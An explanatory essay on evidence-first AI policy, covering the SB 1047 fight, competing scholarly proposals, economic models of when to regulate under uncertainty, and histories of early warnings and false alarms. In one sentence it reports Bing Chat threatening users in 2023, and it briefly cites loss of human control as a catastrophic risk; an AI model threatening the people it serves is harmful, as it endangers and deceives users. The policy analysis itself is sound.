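# Evidence-first AI policy and the charge that it delays action on catastrophic risk

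## What evidence-first AI policy proposes and why it is disputed

Evidence-first AI policy is the view that governments should reduce their uncertainty about AI's risks before they place binding limits on developers. Such a government funds research, requires companies to disclose how they test their systems, collects reports of harm and measures how people use AI. Supporters usually call this "evidence-based" or "science-based" policy. The idea took its present form in the United States in 2024, during a fight over a Californian safety bill, and attracted computer scientists, investors and legislators who disagreed on much else. Critics reply that evidence of the worst harms may come too late to act on, and that industries facing regulation have often asked for more evidence in order to delay it.

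The dispute is about whether evidence must come before action, and what a government may require of a company while the evidence is still limited. Hardly anyone involved opposes using evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the comments that organisations send to US regulators, notes that two administrations with sharply different views of regulation both told federal agencies to base policy on evidence.

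### The basic concepts

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them, because a legal threshold has to be something a company can check in advance. The danger at issue is catastrophic risk, the chance of very large-scale harm such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems.

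*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, follows an international expert review in dividing AI harms by strength of evidence. Evidence was already established for scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations. It was partial but growing for AI-enabled biological attacks, large-scale hacking and loss of control, and experts who read the same findings placed the danger anywhere from months to decades away. A strict standard of evidence therefore favours action on the smaller, familiar harms and delays action on the catastrophic ones.

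A legislature deciding whether to postpone AI regulation must risk one of two errors, a problem known as the evidence dilemma. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. If a chatbot explains how a pathogen spreads, but a search engine returns the same explanation just as quickly, the chatbot adds almost no risk, even if the transcript looks alarming. A chatbot that corrects a novice's failed laboratory procedure, which no search engine does, adds much more. To measure marginal risk, researchers have to test people with and without the model, which takes time and access.

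*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) draws the distinction that matters most for the dispute, between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them document, test and report. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. Justifying the ban takes good evidence that the ingredient does harm, but justifying the label takes much less, since it costs little and gives buyers and researchers new information.

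### The bill, the letters and the veto

California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to test them for the ability to cause "critical harm", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers would also have had to publish how they prevented such harm and when they would shut a model down, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The bill would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms, created a state Board of Frontier Models and protected whistleblowers.

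Two letters of 7 August 2024 show that informed people disagreed about the bill. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the bare minimum, since it had no licensing regime and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission before training a model. The same day, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill rested on a science "still in its infancy". In her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she objected that the bill tied liability to testing standards that did not yet exist. She also wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, while discrimination and misinformation were already doing damage. For the claim about mass casualties, she cited a 2024 paper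 on openly released models by Sayash Kapoor and others, which other scholars cite as a source of the marginal-risk framework.

Eight of California's House Democrats, including Lofgren, repeated much of this to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August. Lofgren supported parts of the bill, including its whistleblower protections and its public computing cluster for researchers. She objected most strongly to the liability clause and a required "kill switch", which she thought would stop companies from releasing open models that smaller firms build on.

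Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a threshold based on cost and computation gives the public false comfort because it misses smaller specialised models that may be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He accepted that there was a problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Such an analysis is a forecast, so Newsom was asking for better predictions. That is a lower standard than proof of past harm, and it differs from Lofgren's.

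In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". The complaint has some merit. Whether training cost is a good proxy for danger is a question about how to design a threshold, and a legislature could have changed the threshold without waiting for more evidence about catastrophe.

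### The scholars' proposal

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which gave the position its name. They presented their approach as a third way between strong regulation against extreme risks and no regulation at all. Their central claim is that "if policymakers pursue highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. Short of such policy, they called for research on marginal risk, transparency requirements for advanced models, early-warning systems that combine laboratory tests with real-world monitoring, technical defences, and less hostility between the camps of AI research.

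They also set four milestones for researchers and policymakers: a taxonomy of risks, studies of AI's marginal contribution to each, a taxonomy of possible interventions, and a blueprint that recommends policy responses to different conditions. The blueprint is the most original part. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help an amateur build a weapon can still agree now on what a government should do if a model shows that ability.

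According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Newsom announced on the day of the veto that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of the seventeen, and other researchers would help the state develop its analysis of frontier models. The resulting California report appeared in June 2025 and recommended disclosure duties, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting adverse events. It also found that the evidence had changed in the nine months since the veto. Developers' own tests showed that models were increasingly able to help novices with dangerous weapons, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

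### Two positions under one label

The phrase "evidence-based" covers two policies that lead to opposite votes on the same bill.

One version of evidence-first policy opposes new rules until someone shows harm. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), written by the trade group NetChoice for an industry coalition, called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a more careful argument in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He held that governments should leave the existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk relative to earlier computer systems, and he argued that earlier alarms had proved false. In 2019 many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far stronger models had since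 been in use for years with minimal effect on threats. Deepfakes had not swung the 2024 presidential election.

Casado credited his approach to leading AI academics, but he defined its key term, marginal risk, differently. The academics count any increase in risk over existing technology, while Casado counts only "a new class of risk" that demands a fundamental shift in policy. A model that doubled the number of people able to culture a pathogen would have a large marginal risk by the academics' definition but arguably none by Casado's, since bioterrorism is an old class of risk. In his essay, Casado calls for thorough research but doesn't propose requiring companies to supply the data it would need. The false alarm over GPT-2 is a good reason to distrust confident warnings, but it is weak evidence about models that can do things GPT-2 could not.

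The other position is that rules should be adopted now, provided they produce evidence. Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, set out its philosophy with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The two Princeton computer scientists compare AI to electricity or the internet, powerful technologies that changed society over decades as people learned to use them, and contrast this view with the expectation of an uncontrollable superintelligence.

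Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers cannot assess AI catastrophe by multiplying its probability by the damage and comparing the product with the cost of prevention, because the probability has no foundation. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from a long record of similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophe has neither a record nor an exact model, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. The costs of restricting AI are just as uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to the liberal principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

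Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Governments should fund research into neglected questions, such as how criminals actually use AI, and use regulation to monitor AI uses and failures where voluntary reporting falls short. They should tell researchers which kinds of evidence would help policymakers decide, and count the information any AI policy produces as one of its benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor also call for resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit damage, and endorse adverse event reporting and whistleblower protection as measures that help however AI develops. They firmly oppose nonproliferation, meaning licences to build powerful models or bans on open ones, because it concentrates control in a few firms and fails once a model leaks.

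The essay predicts that the two worldviews will probably persist whatever new research finds, and that experts are unlikely to reach consensus. If so, a government that waits for consensus before acting will probably never act. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by favouring policies that do not depend on which worldview is right, but this works only for harms that such policies can contain.

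In July 2025 the journal *Science* published a revised version of the scholars' proposal, signed by all seventeen of the 2024 signatories and three people who had led or written the California report. This version is more definite. It says that governments should encourage testing before release, and that outside testers should state who paid them and how much access they had. Major companies should have to disclose more about their safety practices to officials and the public. The article also calls for monitoring of harm after release and for a safe harbor, which would legally protect people who study models in good faith under stated rules. Governments should also strengthen defences that are useful even without AI, such as checks by sellers of biological materials, and set up procedures for reaching scientific consensus. Such requests have since become common among researchers. *The 2026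 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks policymakers for reporting systems that generate evidence from frontier developers.

### The charge of delay

Casper and colleagues wrote in February 2025, between the two versions, and the 2024 text was the main academic work they criticized. They agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that requiring a high standard of evidence before acting can prevent that evidence from ever appearing.

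Developers hold most of the information about how their AI systems behave, and without a legal duty to disclose it, they publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Firms even have a reason not to write dangers down, because a plaintiff's lawyer may later obtain the document, and legal guides advise engineers not to do so. A legislature that refuses to require disclosure until it sees proof of danger may therefore be waiting for records that would exist only if it required them. A period without accidents is also weak evidence of safety, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

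Casper and colleagues therefore argue that poor understanding of AI can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to hurry process regulation. They list fifteen objectives for process regulation, including model registration and incident reporting. Some object that these would burden developers, and Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised many of the same practices. Others fear that the information collected would lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but reply that legislators would then be acting on evidence, as they should under evidence-based policy.

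Casper and colleagues also criticize the 2024 article itself. They argue that its milestones are "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when researchers had reached them, and a published database of AI risks arguably satisfied the first before the article came out. A company could cite unfinished milestones indefinitely. They also found that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties the article did not disclose, including a Meta vice president and founders of AI companies that regulation might affect. In October 2024 the authors added a general note that some had unlisted affiliations, but still did not say which. Casper and colleagues discuss this alongside the record of industries, including tobacco, that prolonged scientific doubt to hold off regulators.

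The charge of delay is strong against the position of NetChoice and Casado, since neither offers a way to obtain the evidence they demand. At a conference that Fortune (2024) covered, Casado said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and should not drive the conversation, though he had been doing so in the fight over the bill.

The charge is weaker against the scholars. They set a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy and proposed transparency requirements from the start, so they and Casper's group were already close on the central question. But they mistakenly left "highly committal" undefined, and within three months Casado was citing expert opinion on marginal risk as a reason to write no new rules.

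The *Science* version seems to answer the criticism, and it cites *Pitfalls*. It acknowledges that people have at times used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, and it explicitly says governments should require disclosure. It lists interests, including Li's company World Labs and Ion Stoica's posts at Databricks and Anyscale. The list also includes ties outside the original five, such as Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta and Yejin Choi's consulting for Nvidia, though some of these may be newer than the 2024 article. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they help legislators decide whose advice to check. The article responds less fully to the charge that its blueprint is vague. It recommends "if-then" protocols, which tie a stated response to stated evidence, but leaves their content to future work.

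### What still divides the two sides

The scholars now ask for mandatory disclosure, so the remaining disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. Part of it is about what counts as evidence. The California report counts prediction, simulation and historical comparison, and notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that physics provides a reliable model of the bomb, but there is no comparable model of superintelligence.

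The boundary between process and substance is also less clear than the food example implies. SB 1047 asked companies to write and publish safety plans, which looks like a process rule. But it attached liability and a shutdown capability to those plans, which could affect the models a company would release. Supporters saw the bill as paperwork with consequences, while Lofgren saw it as a threat to open-source software. Anyone who proposes process rules now and limits later still has to decide when a penalty for a bad process becomes a limit.

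Another problem is whether to trust calls for more evidence. A commentary in the AI policy publication Transformer, on the sudden popularity of such calls in 2024, proposed testing people's sincerity by asking them to name the evidence that would change their minds and the action that should follow. It favoured a law requiring companies to adopt such commitments and keep them, without dictating their content, and noted that SB 1047 would have done this.

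The deepest disagreement is about time. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that the long causal chain between a new capability and its effects gives institutions many chances to step in. If that is right, gathering evidence before acting does little harm. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, concedes that an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisational adoption, so for deliberate misuse the case for learning first depends on defences being ready. It also notes that even transparency, auditing and safe harbors, which both camps support, had yet to produce concrete federal action. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, argues that building the institutions to govern transformative AI takes years,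 so starting when the capabilities appear is starting late. Transformer supposed that a law begun after a model crosses a danger line might take roughly another 24 months.

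## Deciding whether to wait for evidence

Choosing between regulating AI now and studying it first is a problem of timing. Economists have studied such problems since the 1970s, mostly for forests, rivers and the climate. They ask what a rule would cost, how large and how likely the harm is, and how much a government would learn by waiting. The sides in the AI dispute disagree most about the last question.

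### Information and the option to wait

Evidence is useful to a regulator only if it could change what the regulator does. Economists call the gain from deciding with better information the value of information. Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit and there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule would prevent a loss of 1,000. A regulator who cannot learn anything more should adopt the rule, since the expected loss without it is 50. A regulator who could find out at once whether the danger was real would adopt the rule only if it was, at an average cost of 0.05. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.95, which is the most any research programme could be worth in this example.

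That ceiling stays the same if the loss is ten times larger, because the regulator would adopt the rule anyway and the evidence can save only the cost of an unnecessary rule. So a government has little to gain by studying before it imposes a cheap duty, such as publishing test results, but may gain a lot by doing so before it imposes an expensive limit, such as a ban on open models.

Waiting has an extra benefit when a decision is hard to undo. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, both published in 1974, founded the analysis of this problem. For example, an owner could clear a forest for farmland worth 200. Left standing, the forest is worth 300 if its plants yield a medicine and nothing if they don't, with even odds. Its average value is 150, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis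 favours clearing it.

But a one-year survey would settle the question and cost 20 in lost harvests. The owner would then keep a valuable forest (300) or clear a worthless one (180), for an average of 240. Waiting therefore beats clearing by 40, a gain called the quasi-option value, or option value for short. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, waiting gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the uncertainty. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that the option value of an all-or-nothing choice never exceeds the value of information.

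Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as a reduction in an act's benefits, to be weighed against its costs in the usual way. They did not conclude that people should avoid irreversible acts. The reduction can be modest. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

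### Permanent harms and permanent rules

Clearing a forest is irreversible and leaving it standing is not, but a regulator usually faces irreversibility on both sides, as Pindyck (1998) explained in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. A power company that installs pollution scrubbers under a new rule can't get its money back, which is a reason to wait. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to act. In the simplest version of Pindyck's model, uncertainty about future damage means that a government should wait until the damage is well above the level at which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend action. Pindyck also reviews a model by economist Charles Kolstad in which uncertainty can either raise or lower early emissions once policy costs are partly unrecoverable. Economist Charles Sims writes that the irreversibility of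 policy, which comes from sunk costs and political inflexibility, often has a larger effect than the irreversibility of environmental damage.

Irreversibility doesn't settle whether to wait for evidence, because both waiting and acting can do lasting harm. Nobody can bring back the victims of an engineered epidemic or recall the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that make it work) once they have leaked. A bad AI rule can last too, because companies build their compliance departments around it and the firms it protects from competition will defend it. But legislators can make a rule less permanent, for example by giving it an expiry date, and they can't do the same for an epidemic.

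The Collingridge dilemma is the same trap for technologies in general. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that a young technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, it has become so embedded that change is slow and expensive. One response, proposed by the economist Joshua Gans (2024), is to reform institutions and infrastructure so that AI adoption is easier to reverse if its effects prove unwelcome.

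### A worked example

Suppose a danger is real with probability *p* and, if real, will cause a loss *L* unless regulators adopt a rule. The rule costs *c* and fully prevents the loss, so acting now costs *c* whether or not the danger is real.

Regulators who wait pay nothing if the danger is unreal, because their study gives no false alarms. If it is real, the harm may strike during the study, with probability *h*, and cost *L*. If it holds off, the study detects the danger with probability *s*, and the regulators then adopt the rule at cost *c*. If the study misses it, the loss *L* follows. The expected cost of waiting is:

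*p* × [*hL* + (1 − *h*)(*sc* + (1 − *s*)*L*)]

Suppose a rule costs 1 and there is a 5 percent chance that the danger it addresses is real. A real danger would cause a loss of 100 without the rule, with a 2 percent chance that the harm occurs before a study is finished. The study detects 90 percent of real dangers. If the danger is real, waiting for the study has an expected cost of 2 + 0.98 × (0.9 + 10), or about 12.7. Multiplying by the 5 percent probability gives 0.63, which is less than the cost of acting now. A regulator who ignored the chance to learn would have adopted the rule, since never acting has an expected cost of 5. If the loss is 1,000, waiting has an expected cost of about 5.9, so regulators should act at once.

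| Loss (*L*) | Study detects danger (*s*) | Harm strikes first (*h*) | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 1 | Wait |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 5.94 | 1 | Act |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 5.09 | 1 | Act |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.54 | 1 | Act |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 1 | Wait |

When the loss is 1,000, the study's one-in-ten failure rate alone adds almost 5 to the expected loss from waiting. Improving detection to 99 percent or cutting the chance of an early strike to one in a thousand would not justify waiting on its own, but doing both would.

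Much of the dispute over evidence-first policy is about *s* and *h*. Two people who agree that a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance and would be terrible can still disagree about waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that a long causal chain separates a new capability from its effects, which implies that *h* is low and that monitors will have many chances to notice trouble. Casper and colleagues claim that companies won't record dangers unless the law obliges them to, which implies that *s* is low. Transformer's guess that a law might take 24 months also matters, because a warning counts towards *s* only if it leaves time to act.

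Evidence-seeking rules change both numbers, because disclosure duties and outside tests make detection more likely, and faster learning shortens the time in which harm can strike first. The regulators' best choice costs 1 in the second row and 0.60 in the last, so measures that produce this improvement are worth adopting if they cost no more than 0.40, or 40 percent of the cost of the rule itself.

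The example simplifies real decisions by assuming that the rule works perfectly and that the study never raises a false alarm. The second assumption matters little, since a 10 percent false-alarm rate adds about 0.1 to the loss from waiting and does not change the conclusion in any row of the table.

Leaving out temporary rules matters more. Suppose the loss is 1,000 and the study catches 99 percent of dangers, but the harm has a 10 percent chance of striking during the study. Waiting then has an expected cost of about 5.5, compared with 1 for a permanent rule. If regulators impose the rule during the study, at a fifth of its full cost, and keep it only if they find danger, the expected cost is about 0.74. A temporary rule has the lowest expected cost when the harm may strike soon and the study is reliable, provided that legislators will lift the rule and that it doesn't stop the study.

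### How economists model learning about AI

That proviso about the study divides the main economic models of AI regulation. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. With some probability the new technology is heading for a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage there is proportional to how capable the technology has become. A planner who cares about everyone should let a sector adopt when:

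*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) − (*α* − *δ*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is today's gain from switching, where *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies and *α* measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, *μλ* is the planner's current estimate of the rate at which disaster arrives, and *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the value of everything lost from then on, where *δ* is the damage, *ρ* is the planner's discount rate, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are the two growth rates.

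Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so the planner should let the least dangerous sectors adopt first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If the potential damage exceeds the new technology's output, faster growth eventually makes slower adoption optimal, because a more capable technology does more damage and a short delay sacrifices little when future output will be so large. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth makes faster adoption optimal.

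In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts (roughly 10 percent), to cover lesser misuses as well. They assumed that a disaster, if one was coming, would take 20 years to arrive on average, and that half the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it once disaster struck. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

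Adoption is this slow partly because the planner learns slowly. After twenty years without a disaster, the estimate falls only from 20 to about 8 percent. The model includes no testing or disclosure, so it has no counterpart to the study in the worked example. It also limits the damage to sectors that have adopted the technology. That suits a harm such as schools coming to depend on a technology that damages learning, but a single laboratory or criminal can cause a catastrophe for people who never adopted anything. The 40- and 60-year figures are best read as showing that irreversible harm can justify long delay.

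The model also shows that companies left alone would adopt earlier than the planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on this by barring the new technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough, while letting companies in other sectors decide for themselves. To do this, the regulator needs some idea of which uses are most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that faster adoption can become the better choice if regulation can prevent misuse.

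In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and gets a different answer. Their planner learns about harms as time passes, however little people use AI. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only as people use the technology.

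His model has two periods. Suppose that adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each, that a harmful AI would do 3 of damage, and that the planner thinks harm is 40 percent likely and multiplies next period's payoffs by 0.9. Adopting everywhere now loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But it reveals for certain whether the AI is harmful, and the planner can withdraw it if so. The 60 percent chance of a safe second period is worth 0.54, so the planner should adopt AI at once despite expecting a loss at first. Without any learning, the planner would refuse if the chance of harm were above 33 percent. With it, the limit rises to 49 percent. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints the formula for this limit with a sign error, but its payoffs give 49.)

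When adoption can't be reversed, the best choice depends on whether the planner initially expects AI to be worthwhile. A planner who does should hold back to learn more before committing fully. One who doesn't may still want to try a little, in case AI proves safe. If learning happens in laboratories, neither has a reason to hurry.

Environmental economists had this argument in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accepted that if people can learn about a development only by undertaking it, the case for some development is stronger. An oil company, for instance, has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. But biologists can study a forest's plants without felling any trees, and Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental uncertainty was of that sort. Even where learning does require development, they asked how much was needed,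 since full development adds little knowledge if a small trial reveals nearly everything.

Their questions are useful for sorting AI harms. Researchers can test in a controlled trial whether a chatbot helps novices culture a pathogen, without releasing it to millions of people. They can't easily test how years of AI tutoring will affect students' motivation, and Gans uses education as an example of effects that laboratories may miss. Learning by doing is least suitable for catastrophes, since the evidence that the AI is harmful may be the catastrophe itself. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, which he compares to the harms people feared from the internet. His result is a good argument against delaying ordinary AI products to study them, but it gives little support to waiting for real-world evidence of mass-casualty weapons.

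### When nobody agrees on the probability

All these calculations use a probability of danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that for AI catastrophe any such number is baseless. The published estimates give them some support. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes two figures from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He once said he would advise governments to assume a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was more than 50 percent. Bensinger and colleagues themselves expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

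Forecasters with good records in other fields have also underestimated AI. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which such forecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. This example concerns AI capabilities, which are easier to forecast than catastrophes. Williams is broadly sceptical that superintelligence will soon transform the world, but he says he knows of no conclusive argument against it and that the possibility should therefore weigh heavily on collective decisions.

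A decision may not need a precise probability, however. In the second row of the worked example, acting is better whenever the danger is more than 0.84 percent likely, so people who put the risk at 1, 10 and 50 percent should all vote for the rule. In the last row the threshold is about 8 percent, so the person at 1 percent should wait and the other two should act. Disagreement about the probability affects the decision only when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and a legislature can check whether they do without settling which estimate is right.

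Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the loss, the quality of the study and the cost of the rule are just as uncertain as the probability. Minimax regret is a way to decide without probabilities. For each possible state of the world, the regulator works out how much worse each choice would be than the best available one, then picks the choice whose worst shortfall is smallest. In the second row of the table, regulators who wait would lose about 119 if the danger is real, 118 more than if they had acted. Regulators who act would lose 1 unnecessarily if the danger is not real, so minimax regret favors acting.

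The same rule also favours acting in the first and last rows, where waiting had the lower expected loss at a 5 percent risk. Minimax regret gives full weight to the worst case however unlikely it is, so it resembles strict versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty should not excuse inaction against serious harm. Its recommendation is also easy to reverse. Suppose the regulator adds a scenario where the danger is unreal and the regulation itself does 200 in damage, perhaps by concentrating AI in a few powerful firms, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. The worst regret is then 200 from acting and 118 from waiting, so the rule now favours waiting. Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but its recommendation depends on which futures the regulator chooses to consider.

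Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a judgment of this kind themselves. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes what they regard as the median outcome, without putting probabilities on it, and argues that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI proves to be a normal technology. Both claims may be true, but a legislature can't use a median forecast to decide how to treat unlikely outcomes, which include the catastrophes. The median outcome could be entirely ordinary even if the risk of catastrophe were 5 percent.

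Their stronger argument is for measures that help in any future, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have reached similar conclusions from a different starting point. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six possible national strategies and end with several "no-regret steps" that any strategy could build on. Another RAND paper argues that resilience protects profit margins and competitive positions if AI risks prove mild, and may decide whether organisations or even nations survive if they prove severe. Such measures are the easiest to defend when probabilities are unknown. They are also usually cheap, so a government that has taken all of them still has to decide whether to take expensive measures. Gathering information can help with that decision because, as the OECD points out, people who don't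 know the probabilities may learn them by waiting.

### Paying to keep options open

A government can also spend money now so that it can choose later. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) describes "Freedom of Action", a RAND strategy for the United States that takes this approach to superintelligence. Its premise is that nobody knows enough yet to choose the best course.

RAND's analysts set out seven strategies for the United States. It could seek dominance, develop superintelligence jointly with a group of countries that includes China, or prepare society to live with superintelligence through measures such as incident reporting and phased deployment. It could seek a verified global halt, or stop its own frontier work and suppress other countries' programmes, by force if necessary. It could accelerate development and trust markets to produce safety. As a last resort, it could build hardened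 settlements to preserve some of humanity.

Which of these is best depends on five unknowns: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to restrain development, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether governments can suppress AI programmes at all. The first is *h* in the worked example, and RAND's advice is consistent with the arithmetic there. Its analysts favour strategies that buy time and build defences if the danger is close, but the case for acceleration is stronger if it is not.

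Freedom of Action means paying for things that several of these strategies would need, including safety research, officials who understand the technology, information about who has how much computing power, ways to verify international agreements, and emergency plans. Like the survey in the forest example, this spending delays a commitment and improves the eventual choice. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration, and compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

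Keeping options open doesn't have to mean slowing down. A related RAND plan, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), aims to help the United States avoid strategic disaster whatever path AI takes and maximise its leaders' long-term options, without restricting the pace of AI. Critics of evidence-first policy would say that this leaves out the most important option, restraining AI development. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) counts the ability to do so when safety requires it as one of three things that safe development depends on, along with progress in safety research and the ability to judge how dangerous a new system is. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself.

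In the worked example, regulators who detect a danger can always adopt the rule, but in practice they may not be able to. A government with excellent tests but no power to stop a company would detect the danger and suffer the loss anyway, so its *s* would be close to zero. Some options also disappear without early investment. For instance, governments can choose a verified global halt only if they already have the means to verify it.

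## What earlier hazards show about acting early and acting late

The probabilities in the worked example were invented, but regulators have faced the same kind of choice for more than a century. Researchers have searched the record for cases where regulators waited too long or acted on a danger that did not exist.

### Counting the mistakes

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published fourteen histories of hazards, including asbestos and mad cow disease. *Twelve late lessons*, the agency's chapter comparing the cases, reports that effective action came years or decades after the first credible warning in many of them, and more than a century after it in some.

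Mad cow disease is the most awkward of these cases for evidence-first policy. British scientists identified the disease in 1986, and the government kept reassuring the public that there was no evidence of various dangers. But it was waiting for evidence that researchers had hardly begun to collect. They did not study whether cows passed the disease to their calves until 1989, and they eventually found that this happened. Nobody tested until 1996 whether cattle could catch scrapie, the sheep disease that many suspected was the source.

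These histories can't show how often governments act too late, because the editors chose cases where they did. The editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) filled this gap with a review of alleged false alarms.

For that review, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later science gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk was not there. They relied on international expert reviews where these existed, then on national ones, then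 on their own reading of the journals. Their case list divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
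| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu vaccination |

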